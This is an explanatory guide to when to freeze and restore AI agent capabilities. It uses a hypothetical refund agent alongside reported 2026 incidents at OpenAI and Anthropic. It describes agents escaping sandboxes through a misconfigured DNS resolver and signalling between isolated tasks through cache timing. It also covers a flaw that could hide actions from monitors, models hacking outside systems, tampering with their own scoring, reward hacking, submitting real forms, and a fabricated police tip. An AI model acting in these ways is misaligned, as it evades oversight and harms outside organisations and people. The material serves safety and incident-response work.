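OpenAI lets organisations that use ChatGPT control its access to apps, OpenAI's term for connections to outside services such as email and file storage. According to OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*, new apps are generally off by default on the Enterprise and Edu plans, and on by default on the Business plan. In many apps, administrators can enable reading and writing separately. They can also choose whether ChatGPT always asks before acting, asks only before making changes, or carries out low-risk actions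 without asking.

The "Disable new actions" setting covers only actions that an app gains later, so an administrator who used it during an incident would stop nothing that was already running. According to OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026), when an administrator ticks both read and write actions for an app, ChatGPT also selects a setting that turns on any actions added in future. If the support company's controls worked that way, the agent would be able to issue refunds for a shop that had approved only notes and emails, starting the day the company introduced refunds. A new write action should be off by default for every customer, whatever the customer has approved before.

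Administrators can also limit an action without stopping it. OpenAI's parameter constraints restrict what an agent may put in a request, for example by allowing emails only to addresses at approved domains. The shoe shop could use such a limit to let the agent refund the price of the shoes but never the delivery charge. Switching off a whole app is more drastic, because OpenAI then typically revokes the app's access tokens and the agent can no longer read from the service either.

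A customer's switch may not cover every agent the customer uses. The controls on custom connections in ChatGPT don't directly govern the command-line version of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Workspace agents, which teams build and share inside ChatGPT, have their own approval settings. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026), a person must approve their write actions by default, but the agent's builder can change this. Administrators can withdraw or delete such an agent. They can also export logs of its actions, and OpenAI aims for 99% of events to appear there within 30 minutes. A business that watched only those logs could notice a bad refund half an hour late. That delay is acceptable if the agent issues eight refunds a day, but less so if it issues eight a minute.

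### One customer, one integration or everyone

A single wrong refund shouldn't stop the whole service. At the error rate the company has accepted, a full release would produce about 100 wrong refunds a month, so a rule that froze everyone after any mistake would stop all refunds on the first day. How far a freeze should reach depends on where the cause lies and who else shares it:

- *One customer:* the cause is something only that business has. If the shoe shop's delivery charges went out because someone mistyped its returns policy, no other business is at risk.
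- *Everyone with the same integration:* the cause is in the shared connection. A payment connector might report a timeout after the money has gone, for instance, and the agent might try again and pay twice.
- *Everyone:* the cause is in the model, the prompt or the tool server. The same applies if one business's records turn up in another's emails, or if an attacker's message gets a refund out of the agent, because the attacker can send it to the next shop within minutes.

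At first the company usually won't know the cause. If the action can't be undone, it should freeze every customer who could plausibly be affected and release groups as it rules causes out. For refunds, which are capped and partly recoverable, it could start by freezing the businesses on the same integration and widen the freeze if the fault appears elsewhere. With 40 businesses on that integration, about 333 refunds a day would go to clerks, compared with 3,333 if it froze everyone.

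To find the cause, engineers can replay the failed complaint in a sandbox, first with the shop's own settings and then with those of a business on another integration. They need to run each test many times. If the failure occurs only with the shop's settings, the agent can resume issuing refunds for the other businesses. A similar failure at a business with different settings and a different integration suggests that the agent itself is the cause.

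A freeze in June 2026 covered two Anthropic products, although the problem was found in only one. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June. Anthropic says Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The US government learned of their report and issued an export control directive on 12 June. Mythos 5 also became unavailable, although its users were vetted organisations that already had looser safeguards. When the government lifted the controls, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations.

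## Deciding when to freeze a capability

The support company accepts about 100 wrong refunds a month at full volume, so it needs more than an ordinary mistake to justify a freeze, and it should decide in advance what qualifies. The four main grounds for a freeze each need different preparation.

| Ground | What the company needs beforehand | What is enough for a freeze |
|---|---|---|
| A failed test | A pass mark, fixed before the test | A result below the mark |
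| A suspected dangerous ability | A description of the ability and of the harm it could do | Evidence that leaves the company unable to rule the ability out |
| An incident in use | Logs, and a person who reads them | A harmful or unauthorised action that could happen again |
| Safeguards not shown to work | A list of the safeguards the capability relies on | Missing or outdated evidence for any of them |

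A refund to a stranger's card is an incident in this sense because the company decided that this must never happen. Ten similar mistakes in an hour would also count. A wrong refund doesn't count if it is one of the 100 the company already expects.

An unproven safeguard can justify a freeze on its own. For example, if the company's daily test alert fails to arrive, the agent should stop issuing refunds until someone has repaired the alarm, even if every refund so far has been correct.

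OpenAI's decisions in August and September 2026 involved all four grounds, sometimes more than one at once.

### An ability OpenAI could not rule out

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its set of rules for models with dangerous abilities. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model with "High" ability must have adequate safeguards before release, and a model with "Critical" ability must also have them during development. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

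- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems, and write working attacks on them, without human help.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when someone gives it only a broad goal.

Over a few days in early August, OpenAI's tests of Astra, then an unreleased model, showed large advances in coding and hacking. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capability. OpenAI had rated all its earlier models High or lower.

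OpenAI had not yet established that Astra met either condition, but it introduced stricter controls in case the model did. These included isolated test environments, restricted network and tool access, and stronger protection for the model's weights. OpenAI then paused any internal work on Astra that didn't meet these controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would go more slowly until the right safeguards were ready.

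The suspected ability therefore led OpenAI to require stronger safeguards, and work that lacked them had to stop. By 18 August some of Astra's training and testing met the new requirements, but OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that a significant number of workloads were still paused. The company was moving safety and alignment work to the new environments first, which makes sense because pausing research on safeguards can prolong the freeze.

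OpenAI was worried about criminals using Astra and about Astra taking harmful actions that nobody had asked for. OpenAI notes that the second danger also exists during development, so holding back the public release would not have been enough.

On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical. In tests led by experts, the model had combined previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser into an attack that ran commands on the computer when someone opened a file. It had also found a way to give an ordinary user's account full control of a hardened operating system. Two days later the company released the model with stronger protections. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it the most capable model the company had broadly deployed.

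If OpenAI had waited for confirmation, it would have worked on a Critical model under the old controls for another 25 days. But one correct suspicion is weak evidence of how often such suspicions are right, and OpenAI both wrote the threshold and judged whether Astra had reached it.

### A release held back after tests

On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was shelving the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI was also concerned about how accurately the model reported its work to users.

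According to the summary of KSBY's *OpenAI's new AI tool was too capable. Now its release is delayed* (2026), the release was delayed because tests revealed concerning autonomous behaviour. The headline misleadingly attributes the delay to too much ability, which is a different problem. A developer can respond to a dangerous ability by limiting who may use the model. Those restrictions help less if the model ignores limits, because even an honest user's ordinary task can lead to trouble.

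In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative said OpenAI had not publicly defined scope or authorisation. He took the terms to mean that a system should pursue its goals within the limits on what it may do, since having a goal does not give it permission for every action that might help. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, said accurate reporting means telling the user what the model did and what it couldn't complete.

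The refund agent could fail in each of these ways. It might search another shop's orders, which are outside its scope, issue a $90 refund without the approval required above $50, or tell a shopper that her money is on its way when the payment has failed. False reports should have their own strict limit because they delay the discovery of every other kind of mistake.

Baronchelli compared releasing GPT-6.1 Astra to selling a car whose brakes sometimes fail, and thought OpenAI was right to withhold the model. But he pointed out that the published information didn't show how likely it was to cause harm. Without a score and a pass mark, outsiders can't tell whether the model missed OpenAI's standard narrowly or by a long way. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) still used it as an example of the company holding back a model when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

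### A pause after an agent reached the internet

By September OpenAI was training its most advanced models in an "offline world", a stored copy of parts of the web. On 20 September a research model got out by exploiting a configuration error in a DNS resolver, the service that looks up the numerical addresses of websites. The Press Trust of India reported that the model used this opening to query an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and paused all other training, evaluation and use with tools for its most capable models.

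Accounts differ somewhat on why the pause was so broad. The Insider's *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета* describes it alongside growing reports of agents out of control. Shortly before the pause, it emerged that OpenAI's agents had exceeded their tasks while collecting data from US government websites and had found developers' access keys on the Department of Education's site. OpenAI's later statement, quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), gives only the DNS error as the reason. Both may have contributed. A company should record its reasons on the day it freezes a capability, because it will later have to judge whether they still apply.

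During the pause, OpenAI had teams of its own agents try to break out of the research environment. According to OpenAI's account in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found weaknesses that let them escape their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. They also found ways to communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. In one method, described in Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, the agents altered data in a processor's cache, a small fast memory, and timed how long it took to load.

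OpenAI repaired the weaknesses, tightened its network restrictions and resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days. It announced this on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

In the statement The Tribune quotes, the company's main reassurance was that it had found no easy way for agents to reach the internet without the monitors noticing. A difficult route, or one the monitors would notice, could still exist, so the decision to resume depended heavily on the monitors working.

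The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

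OpenAI kept part of the freeze. Its frontier training will stay offline until better safeguards justify wider internet access, though according to Engadget, the company didn't explain what those safeguards would be.

While the pause was still in force, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. Ideally, these documents would be safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk used in other safety-critical industries. Under this proposal, a run would stop if the evidence was missing, even if the model had shown no misbehaviour. OpenAI says it is working towards full safety cases and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

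### When mistakes cost more than the work is worth

For refunds, the support company can use arithmetic to decide how many mistakes are too many. Let v be the value of letting the agent perform an action, L the average loss from a wrong one, and p the share of actions that are wrong. Over n actions the agent saves nv and loses npL, for a net gain of

n(v − pL).

This becomes negative when pL > v, so the company should freeze the action when

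p > v/L.

Suppose each refund the agent issues saves $4 of a clerk's time and each wrong refund loses $200. The break-even error rate is 4/200, or 1 in 50. If a deletion also saves $4 but a wrong one loses $50,000, the break-even rate is 4/50,000, or 1 in 12,500. The $4 counts even when the agent is wrong, because the clerk didn't do the work. The losses include the cost of fixing the mistake.

The support company has set its refund limit at an error rate of 1 in 1,000, which is 20 times stricter than break-even, partly because the businesses bear the losses. At the break-even rate of 1 in 50, the agent would save the company $400,000 a month, but 2,000 wrong refunds would cost the businesses the same amount, an average of $1,000 each. At 1 in 1,000, the average business's expected loss is $50 a month.

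Errors also cluster. Suppose a faulty payment connector makes one refund in ten wrong at the 40 businesses that use it, and every refund elsewhere is correct. If nobody notices for a month, those businesses will lose $5,000 each. But the error rate across the whole service is 1 in 100, which is below break-even, so a company that looked only at the average would leave refunds on. It should apply the limit to each integration separately. Holding ordinary errors to 1 in 1,000 also makes a new fault noticeable sooner.

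The deletion limit has no such margin, although account holders bear much of that loss. A limit 20 times stricter would be 1 in 250,000. By the 3/n rule, the agent would have to make 750,000 deletions without an error to show that it met that limit, which would take more than 31 years at 2,000 a month. The company can't get that evidence, so it has to rely on a clerk's approval and a waiting period before each deletion becomes final.

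Automating deletions is barely worth it, even at the existing limit. It saves $8,000 a month across the whole service, and one wrong deletion costs more than six months of those savings.

### When the loss has no known limit

The calculation is only as accurate as the estimate of L. Suppose letting the agent send an email saves $1. If the average loss from a bad email could be anywhere from $2,000 to $2 million, depending on what the email reveals, the break-even rate is between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 2 million. The company could not feasibly run enough tests to tell whether the agent's rate of bad emails is as low as 1 in 2 million.

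Some kinds of loss have no finite average. Suppose that leaks ten times as costly are ten times as rare. Leaks costing around $1,000 then add as much to the expected loss as leaks costing around $1 million or $1 billion. If there is no largest size, these equal amounts add up without limit, so the expected loss is infinite and no error rate above zero is low enough. Real losses do have some limit, if only because a bankrupt company has nothing more to lose, but its customers may keep losing money after the bankruptcy.

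The company can sometimes put an upper limit on the loss before calculating it. For example, the tool server could allow only one recipient per email, block attachments and reject any message that contains another customer's details. The server already blocks refunds larger than the original payment, which is why $200 is a reasonable average for refunds.

OpenAI couldn't have used the calculation for Astra because it didn't know how likely the model was to attack a critical system or what an attack would cost. Under its framework, OpenAI instead tracks abilities whose risks are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable, and requires safeguards once a model reaches a threshold. A threshold can be in the wrong place, but a developer can apply it without estimating the cost of an attack.

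### Why suspicion should be enough

Suppose the person on duty sees three refunds on one order within a minute, each small enough to pass the tool server's checks. The cause may be a fault in the payment connector or a customer returning three items. Finding out will take half an hour.

Let q be the chance that the fault is real, and p the share of refunds that would then be wrong. Leaving aside the agent's ordinary errors, the company should freeze refunds while it investigates if

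q × p × L > v.

If a real fault would make one refund in ten wrong, a freeze is justified when q, the probability that the fault is real, is above 4/(0.1 × 200), or 20%. If it would make every refund wrong, the threshold falls to 2%. Wrong deletions do more harm, so a fault that made one in ten wrong would justify a freeze at a probability of 1 in 1,250.

An unnecessary half-hour freeze of the whole service would cost only about $280, because clerks would have to handle about 69 refunds at $4 each. They can catch up on any delayed refunds, but the company may never recover money the agent has already sent.

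OpenAI has built a similar preference for stopping into its monitoring. When its system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

Frequent false alarms would still be a problem. If refunds stop every afternoon for no reason, staff will look for a way around the freeze. Dishonest customers could also trigger alarms on purpose, for example by sending suspicious messages to halt a competitor's refunds. The company can limit both problems by freezing narrowly where it can and by requiring a specific observation before a freeze, such as three refunds on order 4417 in one minute. General unease about the agent is only a reason to run another test.

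### Who may stop an agent

At the support company, the person on duty, clerks and security engineers should all be able to freeze any write action for any group of customers without asking a manager. Each shop can also stop its own refunds. Whoever freezes an action only has to record what they saw. The manager responsible for launching the agent can dispute the decision afterwards, while the action stays frozen.

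Lifting a freeze should require more people than starting one. A second person should review a large freeze within an hour, but the freeze shouldn't expire automatically if the reviewer is late, because that would turn refunds back on without new evidence. The company also has to avoid punishing employees for honest false alarms, because an employee reprimanded for stopping refunds will wait for more proof next time.

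OpenAI's 30-minute rule involves a research team that may want its experiment to continue. The rule partly accounts for this by making a pause the default if the teams are still arguing after half an hour. But OpenAI doesn't explain what happens if one team declares an alert false and another disagrees. The support company could settle this in advance by letting any one person it alerts insist on a freeze.

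More senior people make decisions about whole models. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before it goes to customers. Its internal Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

All of these bodies belong to OpenAI or its foundation. OpenAI has promised to slow or stop work on "systems we find ourselves unable to sufficiently safeguard", but OpenAI itself decides which systems meet that description. Barez welcomed the decision to hold GPT-6.1 Astra but argued that such decisions shouldn't depend only on a company's voluntary process. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield called for enforceable limits set by governments. An outside body would be most useful when a company decides not to freeze a capability, because outsiders seldom hear about those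 decisions.

### How much to freeze

The company has to decide which actions and agents a freeze covers, as well as which customers. It should ask what else depends on the part that failed. If the agent issued bad refunds because it trusted a false note, it may also change subscriptions because of that note, so both actions should stop. If a new prompt caused the problem, an older version of the agent may be able to keep issuing refunds. A fault in the tool server's permission checks affects every agent and write action that goes through that server.

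OpenAI's two pauses had different boundaries for this reason. In August it was worried about one model, Astra, so it stopped work on that model wherever the controls were too weak. In September a research model escaped through a configuration error that other models might also have found. Pausing only that model would have left the error available to the others. OpenAI limited the pause to its most capable models, presumably because weaker ones were less likely to exploit such an error.

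The support company may also have to freeze agents that work together, because Baronchelli's research shows that tests of individual agents don't always predict how a group will behave. If two of its agents pass complaints to each other and this leads to a bad refund, the company should stop both from issuing refunds, even if each passes its own tests.

### A freeze starts only when someone notices

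A model can be stopped quickly once someone has decided to stop it. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI can halt the output of models in its research systems within 35 seconds of an instruction. The work stops automatically if OpenAI's monitors detect that a model in training has reached the internet.

Noticing a problem has taken far longer. OpenAI didn't know about its agents' attack on Hugging Face until a week after it happened, according to Fortune (2026).

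The delay was worse in Australia. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August, at least six weeks later, and reported it to the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* lists an Australian government website among the outside systems that the company's agents reportedly hacked. Until it learned of the access, OpenAI would have had no reason to act on this case, even with a perfect off switch and a duty officer with full authority.

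Suppose a fault makes one in ten of the refund agent's refunds wrong across the whole service. In 35 seconds the agent issues one or two refunds, probably all correct. In the 30 minutes that a team might spend checking an alert, it issues about seven wrong ones, costing $1,400. If nobody notices for a week, it issues more than 2,300 wrong ones, costing about $467,000. Comparing refunds with orders every day would therefore save the company far more than a faster switch, which would save almost nothing.

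Better detection takes more computing power. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses about 20% as much as the model activity it covers. OpenAI aims for its monitors to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity, but this target doesn't cover activity they miss. The vulnerability that METR and Redwood found could have hidden hundreds of actions from the monitors.

When the company freezes an action, it should search its logs for earlier cases, because the agent may have made mistakes that nobody noticed. OpenAI has been reviewing its models' past activity since July and has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents.

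The people affected also need to know quickly. The Australian government heard about the Medicare access at least ten and perhaps as many as 40 days after OpenAI did. Until then, OpenAI had given it no reason to change passwords or check its records. If the support company finds that its agent has opened the wrong customers' files, it should tell the shop the same day, without waiting to learn the full extent, so that the shop can withdraw the agent's access itself.

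## Deciding when to lift a freeze

Suppose the support company has frozen refunds at the 40 businesses that share a payment connector. The connector sometimes reported a timeout after a refund had gone through, and the agent then paid the customer again. The next morning an engineer changes a few lines of code and tries a refund, which works. Clerks are falling behind, so everyone wants to turn refunds back on.

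One good refund is poor evidence, because most refunds were good before the freeze too. The company should take these steps before and after it lifts the freeze:

1. Find the cause, and show that removing it stops the failure.
2. Write down the exit criteria, the conditions under which the freeze will end.
3. Replay the incident with the repaired agent.
4. Test the agent on fresh cases that nobody drew from the incident.
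5. Measure how many bad actions the monitor catches and how many good ones it stops.
6. Restore the capability for some of the customers.
7. State what would trigger a new freeze.

### Finding the cause

The double refunds had several causes. The connector misreported payments, the agent tried again without checking whether the first refund had gone through, and the tool server accepted a second refund on the same order. If the company repaired only the connector, the agent would pay twice again as soon as another connector timed out. A better repair is for the tool server to attach a unique number to each refund, so that the payment provider ignores a repeat. Engineers should turn this repair off in a sandbox and check that the double refunds come back. If they don't, something else stopped them, and the company still doesn't know the cause.

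A first diagnosis can be too narrow. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July 2026, the day it began looking for break-ins by its models, and identified three incidents the next day. At the end of July it mostly blamed the way the tests had been set up. By 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it also blamed two faults in the models. They had explained away evidence that their targets were real, and they were willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. Sealing the sandbox protects outsiders from both faults but doesn't remove the faults from the models.

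Anthropic suspected that the models had learned some of this from flawed training environments. In reinforcement learning, an environment is a practice task with an automatic score, and some environments reward cheating or can't be solved without it. To test this, researchers trained a model on 80 real environments that models had cheated in or could cheat in. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other organisations' simulated systems and tampered with its own scoring. It behaved worse than it had before this training, and worse than several of Anthropic's public models.

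The experiment is good evidence that such training can produce this behaviour. It is weaker evidence about what caused the July incidents, because Anthropic had been filtering flawed environments out of its ordinary training and claims only that those environments were probably part of the cause.

Investigations like these can be expensive. Experts cited in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) estimated that OpenAI spent $4 million to $15 million on computing to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

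### Writing the exit criteria

The company should write its exit criteria before it tests the repair, for the same reason that it wrote its original tests in advance. For the double refunds, they might be:

| What the company checks | Result it needs |
|---|---|
| Cause | Double refunds appear in the sandbox with the repair off and disappear with it on |
| Replay | No double refund in 600 replays, each with a forced timeout |
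| Fresh tests | No double refund in scenarios written by engineers who didn't make the repair |
| Monitor | It catches all of 59 planted double refunds and stops no more than 2% of correct ones |
| Unfinished work | A clerk has reviewed every queued refund, and every note about refunds that the agent wrote during the freeze |

Anthropic used a freeze with exit criteria in April 2026, three months before it discovered the break-ins. It was producing training environments faster than it could check them, and people had to judge each one its automated system flagged. It had also found that some runs were accidentally training on the model's written reasoning, which can teach a model to hide its thinking.

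Anthropic froze all changes to the environments in its main training system for about a month while it rebuilt the underlying software and review process and asked the people responsible for each environment to test and repair it. Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments then in use for problems that included rewards for cheating, broken tasks and faulty settings. It reinstated them only after they were fixed, and every repaired environment needed a new certificate before it could enter another training run.

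Keeping out any environment that still had a known fault was a better rule than reopening everything after a month, but it couldn't keep out environments with faults that nobody had flagged. Anthropic acknowledges that it missed some flawed environments, and that these may have contributed to the later incidents.

Anthropic also applied exit criteria to its staff. That spring it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old job. Most had done so by early summer. Anthropic hasn't published the criteria. A team that wants its old job back has a reason to conclude that it has met the criteria, so someone outside the team should decide. At the support company, someone other than the engineer who repaired the refunds should sign off on the repair.

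### Why one clean replay isn't enough

Suppose the connector times out on one refund in five, and the unrepaired agent pays twice after half of those timeouts, so one refund in ten is wrong. If engineers force a timeout in every replay, the unrepaired agent would still pass a single replay half the time.

Ten clean replays in a row would be much better evidence that the repair helped, since the unrepaired agent would manage that only about once in 1,000 attempts. But the repair may not have helped enough. If the repaired agent still pays twice after a share p of timeouts, its chance of ten clean replays is (1 − p)¹⁰, which is 5% when p is 26%. Since one refund in five times out, about one refund in 20 could then be wrong. The company's limit is one in 1,000, so the agent must pay twice after fewer than one timeout in 200. By the 3/n rule, showing this takes 600 clean replays.

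The engineers should run the replays on the unrepaired agent first. If it doesn't fail, the sandbox lacks something that mattered in the real incident, perhaps the delay before the connector replied, and a clean record for the repaired agent wouldn't show that the repair worked.

OpenAI's tests based on the Hugging Face attack provided a comparison of this kind. Astra passed them without any violations. In one version, OpenAI placed decoys around the hardest tasks from the original evaluation, and GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, pursued the decoys 56% of the time.

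Sol's result makes Astra's result of zero more informative, because it shows that the test can provoke the behaviour. But OpenAI had used the same incident to strengthen Astra's safeguards, so the test partly covered familiar material. Astra's result also does not carry over to later versions, as OpenAI found with GPT-6.1 Astra.

Engineers can replay the recorded actions to the monitor, which tests only the monitor, or let the agent act again. If the agent acts again, it may take another route and never reach the point where it originally failed. Starting it just before that point makes this less likely.

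### Tests that don't come from the incident

A repair can be too specific to the incident. For example, an engineer might add a rule that blocks a second refund of the same amount on the same order within a minute. If the agent had always retried immediately, the rule would pass all 600 replays, but an agent that waited two minutes would still pay the refund twice.

People who haven't seen the repair should therefore write a separate set of tests. One might use a connector that reports success when the payment has failed, and another might start two runs on the same order at the same time. The tests should also cover how the agent reacts when the tool server refuses a refund. OpenAI has a similar test that starts just after an automatic reviewer rejects one of the model's actions. The model passes if it stops or looks for a safer way to do the job, and fails if it retries a similar command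 or uses a loophole to avoid the reviewer. Astra never tried to get around the reviewer in this test.

OpenAI tests its safeguards against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its restrictions. It checks that the safeguards still stop the jailbreaks it found earlier, and it has attackers look for new ones.

The fourth break-in that Anthropic found, which its first search missed, shows what old incidents leave out. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally broke its own practice target by giving it a duplicate network address. The model tried eight times to end the task but had no way to. It then attacked an outside organisation's machine, used a password it found there to gain administrator access, and viewed one person's details.

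This model seems to have believed that the machine was part of the exercise, not that the whole environment was simulated. If Anthropic had built a filter from the three incidents it already knew about, the filter might have looked for talk of simulations and missed this one. Unlike the others, this incident also suggests giving agents a working way to quit as a fix.

### Blocking every known case

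On 9 October 2026 Anthropic cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations after finding that Claude models had misused ordinary websites. Previously it had done so only for cyber evaluations and some other high-risk ones. Search Engine Journal reports that Claude Mythos Preview ran into an error in a university's public analysis tool, found a flaw in a script on the server, and used it to run commands there. Claude Mythos 5 took access tokens from a local government's property map and used them to get data that normally costs money. Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* reports that in another evaluation, a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form submitted the real form several times.

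The false police tip from Claude Haiku 4.5 was one of these cases. The model wrote that it remembered seeing someone "matching the description" near a street named on the Philadelphia police department's page, but the page described no suspect. Haiku sent the tip on 18 July, and Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, 72 days later. The police heard about it the week Anthropic published its report. The department said its spam filter had limited the effect but didn't make a fabricated witness any less serious. It called the delay "unacceptable".

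In August, before it restarted its cyber work, Anthropic had searched the records of its recent internal evaluations. The search covered unreleased models and looked for sandbox escapes and faulty sandbox settings. It did not cover Haiku 4.5's actions, because that model was already on sale and had used an ordinary web form in the normal way. The support company could make the same mistake by searching its logs only for double refunds when the agent had also been retrying emails.

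Anthropic says it will keep internet access cut off in its internal AI evaluations until it has confirmed that its security and monitoring reliably catch behaviour like Claude's bypassing of safeguards. It has given no date and doesn't appear to have announced that access has returned. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the company tested its new detection and blocking tools on the reported cases and that they blocked every one.

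That is less reassuring than it sounds. Suppose there were ten cases. If the tools catch a share c of all such actions, their chance of catching ten out of ten is c¹⁰. Setting this to 5% gives

c = 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.74.

So the 95% lower bound on the catch rate is only 74%. A perfect score on ten cases is compatible with tools that miss one bad action in four. Higher catch rates need many more cases:

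| Cases tested, all caught | 95% lower bound on the catch rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

Even these figures assume that the cases are independent and typical of what agents will do in future, but known cases are seldom either. They tend to be the failures that are easiest to find, and engineers usually know about them when they build the tools. Cases also come in groups. The form that one model submitted several times is closer to one case than to several, and The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that all four cyber break-ins happened in evaluations built by the same partner.

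The tools also have to be running. Anthropic runs them in most of its evaluations and most internal use of its frontier models. If tools catch 95% of bad actions in the work they cover, but cover only 80% of the work, they catch 76% of bad actions overall.

Anthropic can get better evidence from the transcripts it is still reviewing. Each newly discovered case is a fair test of the tools if someone runs it before engineers adjust the tools to block it. After that, it is another known case and no longer a fair test.

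### Measuring the monitor

A monitor that stopped every refund would also catch ten out of ten, so the support company has to measure false alarms too, with the monitor on the same settings. This is easy because the company has plenty of correct refunds to test. If the monitor stops 60 out of 3,000 correct refunds, its false-alarm rate is 2%, give or take half a percentage point.

Wrong refunds are rare. If one refund in 1,000 is wrong and the monitor catches 90% of those, a clerk would have to read about 10,000 refunds it let through to find one mistake. It's quicker to plant wrong refunds in the sandbox. To show a catch rate of at least 95%, the company needs to plant 59 and have the monitor catch them all. If it expects the monitor to miss one, it can plan to plant 93 and allow at most one miss. The planted refunds should differ from each other, and the engineers who tune the monitor shouldn't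 see them beforehand.

A raw catch rate also doesn't show how serious the misses are, so when OpenAI replayed a small set of its long-running model's past actions through its new monitor, it graded the misses by severity. The support company should weigh a missed $2,000 refund more heavily than a missed $5 one.

The monitor's alerts go to people, who can dismiss them. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes marked valid flags on its training environments as false positives, and the flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. If a monitor catches 95% of wrong refunds and the person on duty dismisses one valid alert in five, the company stops only 76% of the wrong refunds.

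Anthropic is tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag. The support company could require a specific reason for each dismissal, such as a payment provider's record showing only one payment, and have a second person recheck some dismissed flags. It should also send the planted refunds all the way to the person on duty, so that the test measures the monitor and the person together.

### Restoring in part

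OpenAI resumed its research in stages after the Hugging Face attack. It had first stopped every run in its research clusters in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. OpenAI says it soon restored a more restricted way of executing code, then examined each workload separately to decide whether it could safely resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It delayed the largest planned run for longer while it used smaller runs to gather evidence about the model's behaviour and the new safeguards. Other research and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune.

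In the meantime, OpenAI required stronger sandboxes for code written by models, cut more of its riskier work off from the internet, removed shared services that might be vulnerable, and reduced accounts' permanent permissions. It also improved the scoring used in training to better detect and discourage unsafe behaviour.

OpenAI also extended its monitoring. Before the attack, it had mainly monitored staff use and its biggest training runs, and some runs with tools had no such monitoring. The new system checks the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) the model produces, and passes anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI now requires this for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. That seems to address much of the cause. Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI believes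 that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the attack if it had applied them to the evaluation.

On 28 August OpenAI restarted the large run after putting its new safety and security requirements in place. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September.

Twenty-three days after the restart, a research model escaped through a misconfigured DNS resolver and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI had not said that the model came from the restarted run. But it had designed its August controls so that a breach of one workload or supporting service would not by itself give a model internet access, and a single configuration error seems to have done so. OpenAI had attacked its own research environments during the August pause to look for weaknesses, so either those tests missed the misconfiguration or a later change introduced it.

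Anthropic's evaluations also came back under new rules. It first built a classifier that watches for a model trying to escape its test environment or unexpectedly reaching the internet. The classifier blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its high-risk internal cyber tests to better-isolated sandboxes. It then resumed internal cyber evaluations, and resumed external ones with partners that had to follow these practices:

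- The sandbox has no internet access by default, and the partner verifies this before every evaluation.
- Before the evaluation begins, the model itself looks for ways out of the sandbox under close human supervision, with instructions to stop and report if it escapes.
- The partner confirms that the task has a solution.
- The prompt sets limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet". A statement that the model has no internet access can turn out to be false, as it did in the break-ins.
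- A monitor that knows the limits of the exercise follows the run, and ends it if the model goes beyond them.

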